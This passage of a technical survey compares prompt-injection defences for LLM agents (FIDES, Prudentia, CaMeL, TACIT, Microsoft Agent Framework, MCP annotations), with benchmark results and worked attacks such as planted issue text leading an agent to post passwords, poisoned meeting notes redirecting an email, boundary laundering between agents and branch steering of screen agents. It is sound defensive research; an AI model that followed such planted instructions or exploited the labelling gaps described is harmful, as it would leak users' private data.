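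The next table shows how many user tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The figures are averages across the four applications.

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with one label for the conversation | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

When the whole conversation shared one label, turning on the checks halved the number of completed tasks. The loss was greatest in Slack, where GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 93% to 20%. Using variables recovered part of the loss, and it helped more with o1, a reasoning model that made fewer mistakes with them. GPT-4o confused variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched an unneeded list of channels, which made the context untrusted.

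The travel tasks were an exception. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent with checks completed 73% of them and FIDES only 41%. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context, so the single label did little harm, while FIDES still had the extra work of handling variables.

Better models can't remove the whole loss because some tasks are data-dependent, including about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. In a typical banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Type-based endorsement might help with some of these tasks, but the researchers didn't test constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

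### Newer models and benchmarks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, from the same Microsoft team, repeats the experiment with newer models and a person who can approve blocked calls. It also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the labels and the rules. Before revealing a variable, Prudentia must explain why it needs the contents and which tools it will call afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

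These are the results for GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| One label for the conversation | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

Prudentia's result is the best evidence that an agent can keep strict checks and still finish most of its work, but the result depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3%. The researchers also assumed that a person would refuse every action an attacker had caused.

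Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in GitLab issues and Reddit posts. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the website and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the planted text. The same result would be harder to achieve with a triage agent that has to act on the contents of an issue.

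In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent, a setup closer to the single-label agent than to full FIDES. All the agents compared here also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 84% to 33%. The researchers then tried a policy that checks whether the user requested the action and where each argument came from. With this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63% of tasks. Much of the drop in completed tasks under the FIDES policy therefore comes from judging a call by its whole context. Rules about individual arguments can avoid some of that drop, but somebody has to write them for each tool.

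AgentDojo's attacks are no longer much of a test for the strongest models. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their evaluation because its attacks never succeed against frontier models, even without a defence. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, every model tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks with no policy in force. The benchmark is now more useful for measuring how much legitimate work a policy prevents.

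Kravchenko and colleagues instead used two newer benchmarks and three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They compared their own system, APPA, with two configurations of FIDES that they built from the documentation for Microsoft's middleware. In some episodes of the 24-task AgentThreatBench, they used a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions found in data. With this prompt, attacks succeeded in 25% to 31% of episodes against the configuration that tracked labels and checked sinks, and in 5% to 25% against the one that also hid text in variables.

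All 103 successful attacks on the first configuration came from the benchmark's memory-poisoning tasks. The policy did not check data going from the agent's memory to the user. In the other benchmark, a set of office tasks called Bench-Corp, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of episodes against both configurations. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the FIDES policies they used did not express many of the rules these tasks test, such as exactly who may receive a document.

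APPA let no attacks through in 1,320 episodes. Its developers designed Bench-Corp and chose the FIDES policies, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better. But it shows that attacks can succeed through paths and rules the policy leaves out, even when labels and checks work as designed.

### What the guarantee depends on

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* claims that policies of this kind eliminate prompt injection "by design" if the labels and policies are correct. Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for their own guarantee that also apply to FIDES. Every relevant action must pass through the check before it takes effect, and the facts given to the check must accurately describe what happened and what influenced it.

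The first condition is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the check. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect changed the agent's final answer, which did not pass through the check. Their system also can't control code that opens its own network connection instead of using a tool or library connected to the check.

A less obvious failure can occur when one tool both reads and publishes data. Suppose the triage agent has a tool that reads a file and attaches it to a public comment in one call. The conversation is labeled public before the call, so the check allows it. By the time the result arrives with a private label, the file is already public. Kravchenko and colleagues prevent this by declaring in advance what each tool will read and adding the corresponding label before the check, which works only if the declaration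 is correct.

FIDES also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. If an attacker writes a tool's description, it enters the conversation with the label ⊥, and the policy treats whatever the model does next as trusted.

The second condition depends on the labels at the sources, and the lattice does not protect against a missing one. Joining ⊥ with a label changes nothing, so a program that adds nothing for a missing label in effect treats the data as trusted and public. The interpreter for Garby and colleagues' language assumes that unlabeled values are trusted and public, and programmers mark only the exceptions. Their proof guarantees that a label will follow the data everywhere, but labeling at the source is still opt-in. If the developer of `read_issue` forgets to mark issue titles, the verified program will still propagate the wrong label.

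Kravchenko and colleagues give unlabeled results a separate status, "unknown". An agent can keep using this data until a sink requires its label. The program then calls a function registered by the developer to determine the label, and blocks the action if the function can't do so. A forgotten label therefore leads to a blocked action, provided the sink has a rule.

Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues labeled an email as readable by its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. According to Microsoft, GitHub's server for agent tools uses a cruder rule that marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This rule is easy to apply to everything the server returns, but it marks a public file as untrusted even if only maintainers can edit it. It also marks a customer's bug report as trusted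 if a support worker has pasted it into a private repository, including any instructions hidden in the report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using signed documents and authenticated authors to justify more precise labels. That could correct the label on the maintainers' file, but a signature on the pasted report would only identify the support worker.

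## How do dual-model designs keep untrusted text away from the planner?

The planner in FIDES can reveal a hidden variable when it needs the contents, and the revealed text can then mislead it. Stricter designs remove that option by dividing the work between two models, so that the model choosing the tool calls never reads untrusted text.

### Willison's dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three parts:

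- A privileged model takes the user's requests and has access to the tools. It is the planner, and it never sees untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison would have developers assume that it could "go rogue at any moment".
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results and passes text to the quarantined model.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

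1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model replies "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

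If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model has the tool but receives only the names of the variables. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories and reports the result to the privileged model, provided the controller checks that the answer is one of those categories.

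Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". An attacker can still use the summary to deceive the user, for example by persuading them to paste private data into the attacker's website. Willison also worried about complexity, because a single new feature that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. A controller that stores every tool result in a variable reduces this risk, since a new tool's output stays hidden even when its developer gives no thought to attackers. If the controller hides only the results that developers have marked as untrusted, the pattern has the same weakness as other opt-in labeling.

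### A safe plan with a harmful argument

The pattern also has a gap that no controller setting closes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) described it, and Willison acknowledged that he had missed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner can work out the steps without reading the notes: find them, extract the address and name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to extract the address, and if an attacker has planted text there, it may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

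The pattern protects the control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that go into those actions).

### How CaMeL handles the same request

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to protect both. Its planner writes the whole task as a program before any tool runs, in a restricted form of Python. For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

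```
notes = find_meeting_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailStr)
title = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes, str)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a provenance label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the label's two parts. Sources records where the value came from, and Readers lists who may see it. The interpreter also records which values each new value depends on. Suppose everyone at the meeting can read and edit the notes, but only the user and Bob may read the document.

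| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `title` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's files, selected by `title` | The user and Bob |

When the program calls `send_email`, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that receives the arguments with their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment, it allows an email to Bob but denies one to an attacker's address, and the program then stops or asks the user for approval.

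The attacker could still change the title so that Bob receives a different document he is allowed to read. The policy would permit this because it checks only who may read the document. A stricter policy could require both the address and the title to come from the user. That would stop this attack but also block the legitimate request, because the user relied on the notes for both details.

In CaMeL, the planner finishes its program before the first tool returns anything, so a developer who forgets to label a tool's output doesn't expose the planner to that text. The missing label can still cause harm at a sink, where a policy may accept an attacker's value as trusted.

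### Results and failures

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's AgentDojo results for two models from 2025. The table shows how many user tasks each model completed during an attack.

| Application | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
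| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

Only one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials. Completion rates vary much more. Gemini completed 1.4% of travel tasks, probably because of a problem with planning in CaMeL's format, since the same model completed 64% of them in the system Odersky and colleagues built.

Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. Policies blocked most of the remaining 26, even though those tasks were legitimate.

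*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialist agents. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had switched off all policies, so none of the loss came from blocked calls.

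Most of the failures happened because the planner had fixed its program before seeing any data. In some tasks, the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step at that point, but CaMeL's program can't. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the program continued anyway. The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool description. An ordinary agent doesn't need this information because it sees the output.

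If a policy blocks the last step of a long program, all the earlier work is wasted. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, therefore checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of which steps can follow which, and searches for a path that would violate a policy. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. This feedback is safe to show the planner because no tool has run yet.

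CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in full. Most of the others depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if each agent follows the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

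The planted instruction reached the coordinator only as a hidden variable, so the coordinator's planner never received its text. But the coordinator's program inserted the variable into its request to the messaging agent, which treats incoming requests as trusted user input. The messaging agent's planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The multi-CaMeL paper calls this boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL addresses it by dividing each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This rule is default-on because it applies to every tool's output.

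On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger of boundary laundering, because AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to exploit it. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some dependencies between values. The current code may therefore accept an instruction it should reject.

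### Agents that use a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking, and looking again, but CaMeL's planner is not allowed to see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second quarantined model judges whether the description meets a condition, such as "a cookie notice is visible". That judgment determines which branch runs.

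The resulting programs average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five tool calls for AgentDojo. Roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that never run. The planner also needed detailed advice on writing them. The agent completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts with a general prompt, and 35 with the advice.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the agent completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts but only 31 on the first. In real use, the system would need a way to identify the successful attempt, and failed attempts might already have changed the user's files.

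The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sends the planner the full history at every step. Planning once therefore uses far fewer tokens in long tasks.

An attacker can't add an action to the program but may be able to influence which branch runs by misleading the vision model about what is on the screen. The researchers call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but found attacks that defeated these defenses. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because a policy can allow or block an email based on its recipient, but the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

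### Restricting what the quarantined model may return

Willison's exception for fixed categories lets the planner receive some information about untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows the quarantined model to return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed set. No single value of these types can hold a sentence, but a long list of numbers could encode one, so the design also limits the length of lists.

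Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent takes account of product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email. The planner sees only which time slots the other person has suggested.
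- A bug-fixing agent works from public bug reports. The planner sees the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of files and line numbers to examine.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
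| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no successes, because a score or a time slot contained nearly everything the planner needed. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes, because a line number shows where a fault might be but not what the program should have done.

The restriction prevents an attacker's wording from reaching the planner, but the values can still be false, as with restricted answers in FIDES. A dishonest bug report could direct the planner to code that works correctly. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their threat model. Taking the median limits the effect of a single fake review, though not of a hundred. Developers also have to design a form for each task, and the one for bug fixing took considerable testing.

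### Agent-written code that a compiler checks

Odersky and colleagues move much of the checking from an interpreter to a compiler. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write short programs in Scala and runs only those that compile. It relies on capabilities, which are objects that let code do something, such as write to a particular file or contact a particular server. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in each function's type which capabilities it can use. A function that uses none, called a pure function, can calculate a result but can't save or send anything.

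TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`, and the agent's code can work on the contents only through pure functions. Suppose `outbox` is a file that the agent may write to:

```
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(text => text.length)                     // compiles
key.map(text => { outbox.write(text); text })    // compile error
```

The result of the second line is also `Classified`. If the agent prints it, the user sees the number and the planner receives only asterisks. To summarize a secret document, the agent's program sends it to a separate model that the user trusts and gets back a wrapped summary. The compiler also forbids type casts and similar features that could remove the wrapper.

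This arrangement protects different data than Willison's does. TACIT hides secrets from the planner, but the planner may still read a stranger's text and be misled by it. If a planted issue deceived the triage agent, the agent couldn't publish a wrapped password file, but it could still post a misleading comment because it has the capability to comment.

Odersky and colleagues tested whether planted instructions and openly malicious requests could make two models leak secrets from a folder in a software project. With the wrapper, neither model leaked a secret in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing Scala instead of making normal tool calls hardly affected ordinary work. The agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher on a customer-service benchmark, and the one model tested on software repairs scored 1.6 points lower.

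With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL in all four applications, and only 53% of the office tasks, compared with CaMeL's 81%. The TACIT paper describes the two systems' completion rates as comparable, which overstates TACIT's results. However, TACIT has an advantage in long conversations, because its `Classified` values stay wrapped from one request to the next, whereas a value in CaMeL loses its label if it enters the planner's conversation as ordinary text.

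*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same Scala feature for agent-written code that fills a gap in a larger program. The code can use only the capabilities available in that gap, so the surrounding program determines what the agent can do.

TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing, and its compiler can't check external programs that the agent starts. Its secrecy label is also opt-in, so a file is `Classified` only if somebody has listed its folder as secret, as the researchers did for their tests. If a developer leaves a password in a settings file outside the listed folders, the planner can read it as plain text.

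### When the next step depends on the text

Data-dependent tasks, which already limit FIDES, are harder still for a planner that can never reveal a variable. How hard they are depends on whether the planner can foresee the possibilities. Three requests to the triage agent show the range:

- "Close issue 12 if it duplicates another issue." The planner can write both outcomes in advance and leave the yes-or-no question to the quarantined model.
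- "Find out why the build fails and fix it." Each error message suggests the next thing to try. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that planning everything first suits software engineering less well for this reason.
- "Do what the latest email from the maintainers asks." The steps exist only in the email, so the planner can't write them beforehand.

Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks are more predictable than they look, since a good planner can anticipate most of what a screen will show. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured smaller losses with stronger models, which fits this view. Better planners should therefore help most with requests like the one about the broken build, where the possible causes are familiar even if nobody knows which one applies.

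These designs will help less with the maintainers' email, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in outside text, which is also what an attacker wants. CaMeL can't do this at all because its plan can't depend on what the tools return, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* points out. Restricting the answer to fixed choices works only if the developer has listed every action the maintainers might request. Otherwise, somebody has to endorse the email, and that decision requires a reliable record of who wrote it.

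## What do current frameworks and protocols do when a label is missing?

Widely used frameworks rarely have a reliable record of who wrote each piece of text, so their default assumptions matter. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents in Python and .NET, includes an optional version of FIDES. Microsoft promises in its documentation that an unannotated tool "fails closed rather than open". This promise does not hold for confidentiality, and another passage in the same documentation casts doubt on whether it holds for integrity.

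The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets worst-case defaults for a tool that has no description of its risks, but client programs can ignore them. WebMCP, a related interface for websites, relies on each site to warn the agent about outside text.

### Attaching FIDES to an agent

FIDES first appeared in version 1.3.0 of the Python edition on 7 May 2026, according to the release notes in *github microsoft/agent-framework python-1.3.0* (2026). Microsoft announced it on 20 May, still calls it experimental, and says a .NET version is coming soon.

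To use it, a developer creates a `SecureAgentConfig` object and adds it to the agent. The object installs middleware that runs before and after every tool call to track and check the labels. It also gives the agent hidden variables and a quarantined model, as in the research version.

An agent without this object has no FIDES labels. According to Microsoft's safety guidance, Agent Framework also runs every tool without asking the user unless the developer requires approval. If the triage agent's developer doesn't know about FIDES and hasn't set up approvals, the agent can read a stranger's issue and then call `write_file` with no check in between.

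Once a developer attaches the object, most of its settings start in the safer position.

| Setting | Default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | FIDES checks each tool's rules before running it |
| `block_on_violation` | On | A call that breaks a rule returns an error |
| `approval_on_violation` | Off | The user can't override a blocked call |
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | On | Untrusted results go into variables, and the planner sees only their names |
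| `default_integrity` | Untrusted | Applies to tool results with no declared integrity |
| `default_confidentiality` | Public | Applies to tool results with no declared confidentiality |
| `allow_untrusted_tools` | Empty | No ordinary tool gets special permission to run in an untrusted context |
| `quarantine_chat_client` | None | The quarantined model returns only placeholder text |

Microsoft's triage example changes two of these defaults. It turns hiding off, so the planner reads the stranger's text, and it turns approvals on, so the user can override a block. Microsoft explains that it did this to show the policy checks working by themselves, but a developer who copies the example into a product gets weaker protection than one who keeps the defaults.

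With every setting left at its default, FIDES hides the issue in a variable, but no quarantined model has been chosen, so a request for a summary returns placeholder text. The agent can then read the issue only by calling `inspect_variable`, which taints the conversation. To get a summary without tainting the conversation, the developer has to choose a second model.

### Which label does an unlabeled tool get?

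A developer can label each item that a tool returns, which suits a tool whose results mix trusted and untrusted data. If everything from the tool has the same integrity, the developer can instead declare `source_integrity` once for the whole tool. Microsoft has published three descriptions of what happens when the developer does neither:

- The announcement lists it as a limitation that FIDES treats such a tool as trusted and public.
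- The documentation's list of settings gives the default as untrusted and public.
- The documentation's section on labeling sources says that the result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs.

The first and third descriptions are compatible, because a result that starts as trusted and then joins the labels of its inputs ends up with their label. The second conflicts with both whenever the inputs are trusted.

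Suppose the triage agent gets a tool for downloading web pages:

```
@tool
async def fetch_page(url: str) -> str:
    return await download(url)
```

A user might give an agent the address of a forum thread to read. The address is trusted because it came from the user, but strangers wrote the thread. If the tool's result inherits the label of its inputs, FIDES labels the thread as trusted, and an instruction planted there can lead the agent to call `write_file` without breaking a rule. If FIDES treats unlabeled results as untrusted, it blocks that call.

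Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. Perhaps `default_integrity` applies only to tools with no labeled inputs, in which case the forum thread would still count as trusted. Or Microsoft may have tightened the default and left the older description in place. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the announcement, Microsoft asked developers whether it should treat undeclared tools as untrusted. The documentation repeats the announcement's list of limitations almost word for word, but its item on undeclared tools gives the stricter default.

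Inheritance is a sensible rule for a tool that only transforms its input, because a summary should be only as trusted as the text it summarizes. But `summarize(text)` and `fetch_page(url)` both take and return a string, so the framework can't determine from their definitions which one brings in new data. Marking both results untrusted would sometimes block a harmless summary, but letting both inherit is more dangerous because it would sometimes mark a stranger's web page as trusted.

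One line removes the uncertainty for a particular tool:

```
@tool(additional_properties={"source_integrity": "untrusted"})
```

A developer can also write a test that calls `fetch_page` with a trusted address and checks the label on the result. The test is worth keeping because the feature is experimental and its behavior may change between versions.

Setting `source_integrity` to trusted can create a gap. In the research version, the label on a tool's result combined the labels of all its inputs. In Agent Framework, `source_integrity` replaces the label inherited from the inputs. A developer might declare a text-formatting tool trusted because its code is simple and safe. If the agent then passes a stranger's issue through the tool, the formatted issue is labeled trusted. The conversation may stay untrusted if the planner has already read the original, but a later session could load the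 formatted copy as trusted data. The setting acts as an endorsement here, which a reviewer could not tell from its name.

Changing `default_integrity` to trusted has a wider effect, because it applies to every tool without a declaration. Microsoft recommends this only for a closed set of fully vetted tools. Even then it can be risky, because vetting a tool doesn't vet the data it returns. For example, `read_issue` can work correctly and still return text written by an attacker.

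By default, a content item with no security label of its own counts as trusted and public. Microsoft calls this a safe default for data the developer controls, such as a fixed instruction. It is less safe for text that enters by a route other than a tool, because the stricter default covers only tool results.

### What does an undeclared sink do?

A developer can give a sink two rules. `accepts_untrusted: False` stops the tool from running in an untrusted context, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` sets the most sensitive context it may run in. In Microsoft's example, `write_file` has the first rule and `post_comment` has the second, with its limit set to public.

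It is unclear what happens when a tool that declares neither is called in an untrusted context. The `allow_untrusted_tools` list suggests that FIDES blocks the call. Microsoft describes the list as the set of tools that may run even when the context is untrusted, and includes `read_issue` because the agent must be able to fetch issues at any time. `read_issue` would not need to be listed if it could run anyway.

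The worked example suggests the opposite. `read_file` isn't on the list and declares no rule, yet Microsoft says the agent may call it after reading the hostile issue. `post_comment` isn't on the list either, and FIDES refuses it only because the context has become private. In the announcement's introduction, Microsoft says that FIDES refuses `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope, but under the steps described later, the agent could post an ordinary reply to the issue.

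The worked example is probably the better guide because it follows the calls one at a time. It sets `accepts_untrusted: False` on `write_file`, which would be redundant if FIDES blocked undeclared tools, so FIDES seems to allow them. If so, the issue-closing tool that a colleague added without a rule would run in an untrusted context. FIDES may be default-on for unlabeled data, but its checks on sinks appear to be opt-in.

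Until Microsoft clarifies this, developers should declare both rules on every tool that changes or sends anything. Microsoft lists stricter per-tool declarations as future work.

`fetch_page` also needs rules as a sink, because a web request can carry private data in its address and leak a secret while the tool appears only to read. Microsoft recommends putting data-fetching tools on `allow_untrusted_tools`, and a developer who does so could easily forget to set a confidentiality limit on them. The safest combination for `fetch_page` is to label its output untrusted and set its confidentiality limit to public.

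### Private data that nobody labeled

Microsoft's secure default treats an unlabeled result as untrusted, which is the cautious choice for integrity, and as public, which is the least cautious choice for confidentiality.

The triage example depends on a developer labeling the output of `read_file` as private. The table shows what should happen if the developer forgets to, assuming that hiding is off, as in Microsoft's example, and that `post_comment` can run in an untrusted context.

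| Step | `read_file` labeled private | `read_file` not labeled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the stranger's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the password file | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, public |
| The agent tries to post the passwords | Refused | Allowed |

The check on `post_comment` works correctly in both columns, but in the second the passwords are labeled public, so it lets them through. The default keeps outside text from being trusted when its label is forgotten, but it doesn't prevent the leak that Microsoft uses to introduce the feature.

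Turning hiding back on would help, because FIDES would put the unlabeled file in a variable, but the gap would remain because the planner can reveal a variable. A developer could instead change `default_confidentiality` to private. The agent could then no longer post a public comment after using any unlabeled tool, even one that lists public issue titles. This restriction may explain Microsoft's choice, but a team whose agent handles secrets should probably accept it.

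The middleware's confidentiality labels are also less precise than the lists of readers in the research version. Agent Framework has three levels: public, private and `user_identity`, for the most sensitive data, such as credentials and personal details. These levels can keep passwords out of a public comment, but they can't prevent the leak in Microsoft's earlier example of Alex's email. Priya's unreleased sales figures and Marco's question would both be private. An email tool allowed to send private data would let Alex's agent send the figures to Marco, while one allowed to send only public data would block every reply that drew on private mail. FIDES can't distinguish Marco from Priya here because the label includes neither name.

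### Labels in saved conversations

Labels also have to survive when an application saves and reloads a conversation. Microsoft's notes for version 1.26.0 of the Python edition, dated 13 November 2026 and reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list several fixes to this part of FIDES.

One fix makes FIDES conservatively classify replayed messages (earlier messages that a program sends to the model again) if they have no provenance stamp. For example, the triage agent might pause overnight with a stranger's issue in its history. If the issue were replayed without its stamp and treated as trusted, the agent could take actions that FIDES had blocked before the pause.

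When the model provider keeps the history on its own servers, FIDES now requires its local record to match that history exactly. If the history has changed, or the provider has archived part of it, FIDES stops before sending anything to the model or carrying out an approved call. It also ties each approval to the exact stored call, so a user's consent to one action can't authorize a different one.

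One change raises the minimum version of a Python library so that the private markers FIDES uses for replay keep their identity when a program copies a message. A developer could label every source correctly without suspecting that copying a message might affect its provenance.

Version 1.26.0 also added an optional function, `message_labeler`, that lets an application classify messages from context providers. These components, which could include a memory system, add material to the conversation without a tool call. Developers have to write the labeling function themselves.

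Six months after the first release, Microsoft was still finding ways the software could lose or misapply a label. The notes don't report that anyone exploited these flaws. Most of the fixes fail closed, which will interrupt some legitimate conversations but shows that information is missing.

In the same month, Microsoft changed other defaults in the .NET edition, even though this could break existing programs. Workflows that make web requests now need an explicit list of permitted hosts, and an empty list blocks every request. Two code-execution components now withhold tool error details unless a developer enables them. Microsoft evidently accepts some disruption for safer defaults, but developers must still attach FIDES themselves.

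### MCP's assumptions about an undescribed tool

Agent Framework's labels apply inside one program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a client, such as an agent, to servers that provide tools and may belong to someone else. Since March 2025, a server has been able to describe each tool with annotations. According to the MCP blog, four of these annotations describe risk, and each defaults to a cautious value if the server omits it.

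| Annotation | Value when absent | What the client should assume |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool may change something |
| `destructiveHint` | True | The change may destroy something |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating a call may have a further effect |
| `openWorldHint` | True | The tool may deal with outside parties |

The last one is the closest to a provenance label. The blog recommends treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. A client that followed this advice would label the results of every unannotated tool as untrusted.

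Microsoft's article on information-flow control suggests how to build a policy from these annotations. A client could always allow a read-only tool that doesn't contact outside parties. It could allow a read-only tool that does contact them only if every argument is public, to avoid leaking secrets in a web address. Destructive tools might always need the user's approval. The client would label results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private, and would assume that any argument may appear in the result.

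Suppose the triage agent gets its tools from an MCP server whose author wrote no annotations. The client would treat `read_issue` as destructive and open-world, so it would unnecessarily ask the user for approval before fetching an issue, then label the stranger's text untrusted. If the author later set `readOnlyHint` to true, the client would stop asking but still label the text untrusted. If `read_file` required a login, its output would be private even if nobody had labeled it, whereas the middleware treats unlabeled output as public by default.

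MCP's cautious default values for missing annotations would be the most complete default-on scheme in any of these products, but they take effect only if a client implements them. Annotations are optional in MCP to keep the protocol easy to adopt, and many servers leave them out. Clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious values, and most trust a server because the user chose to install it. When the blog reviewed clients in March 2026, none showed annotations in its approval prompts.

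Developers who build autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to run tools in a sandbox, while businesses want more annotations than the protocol has. Enforcing the protocol's cautious defaults would please businesses but give agent developers a reason to bypass those defaults.

### What if the server lies?

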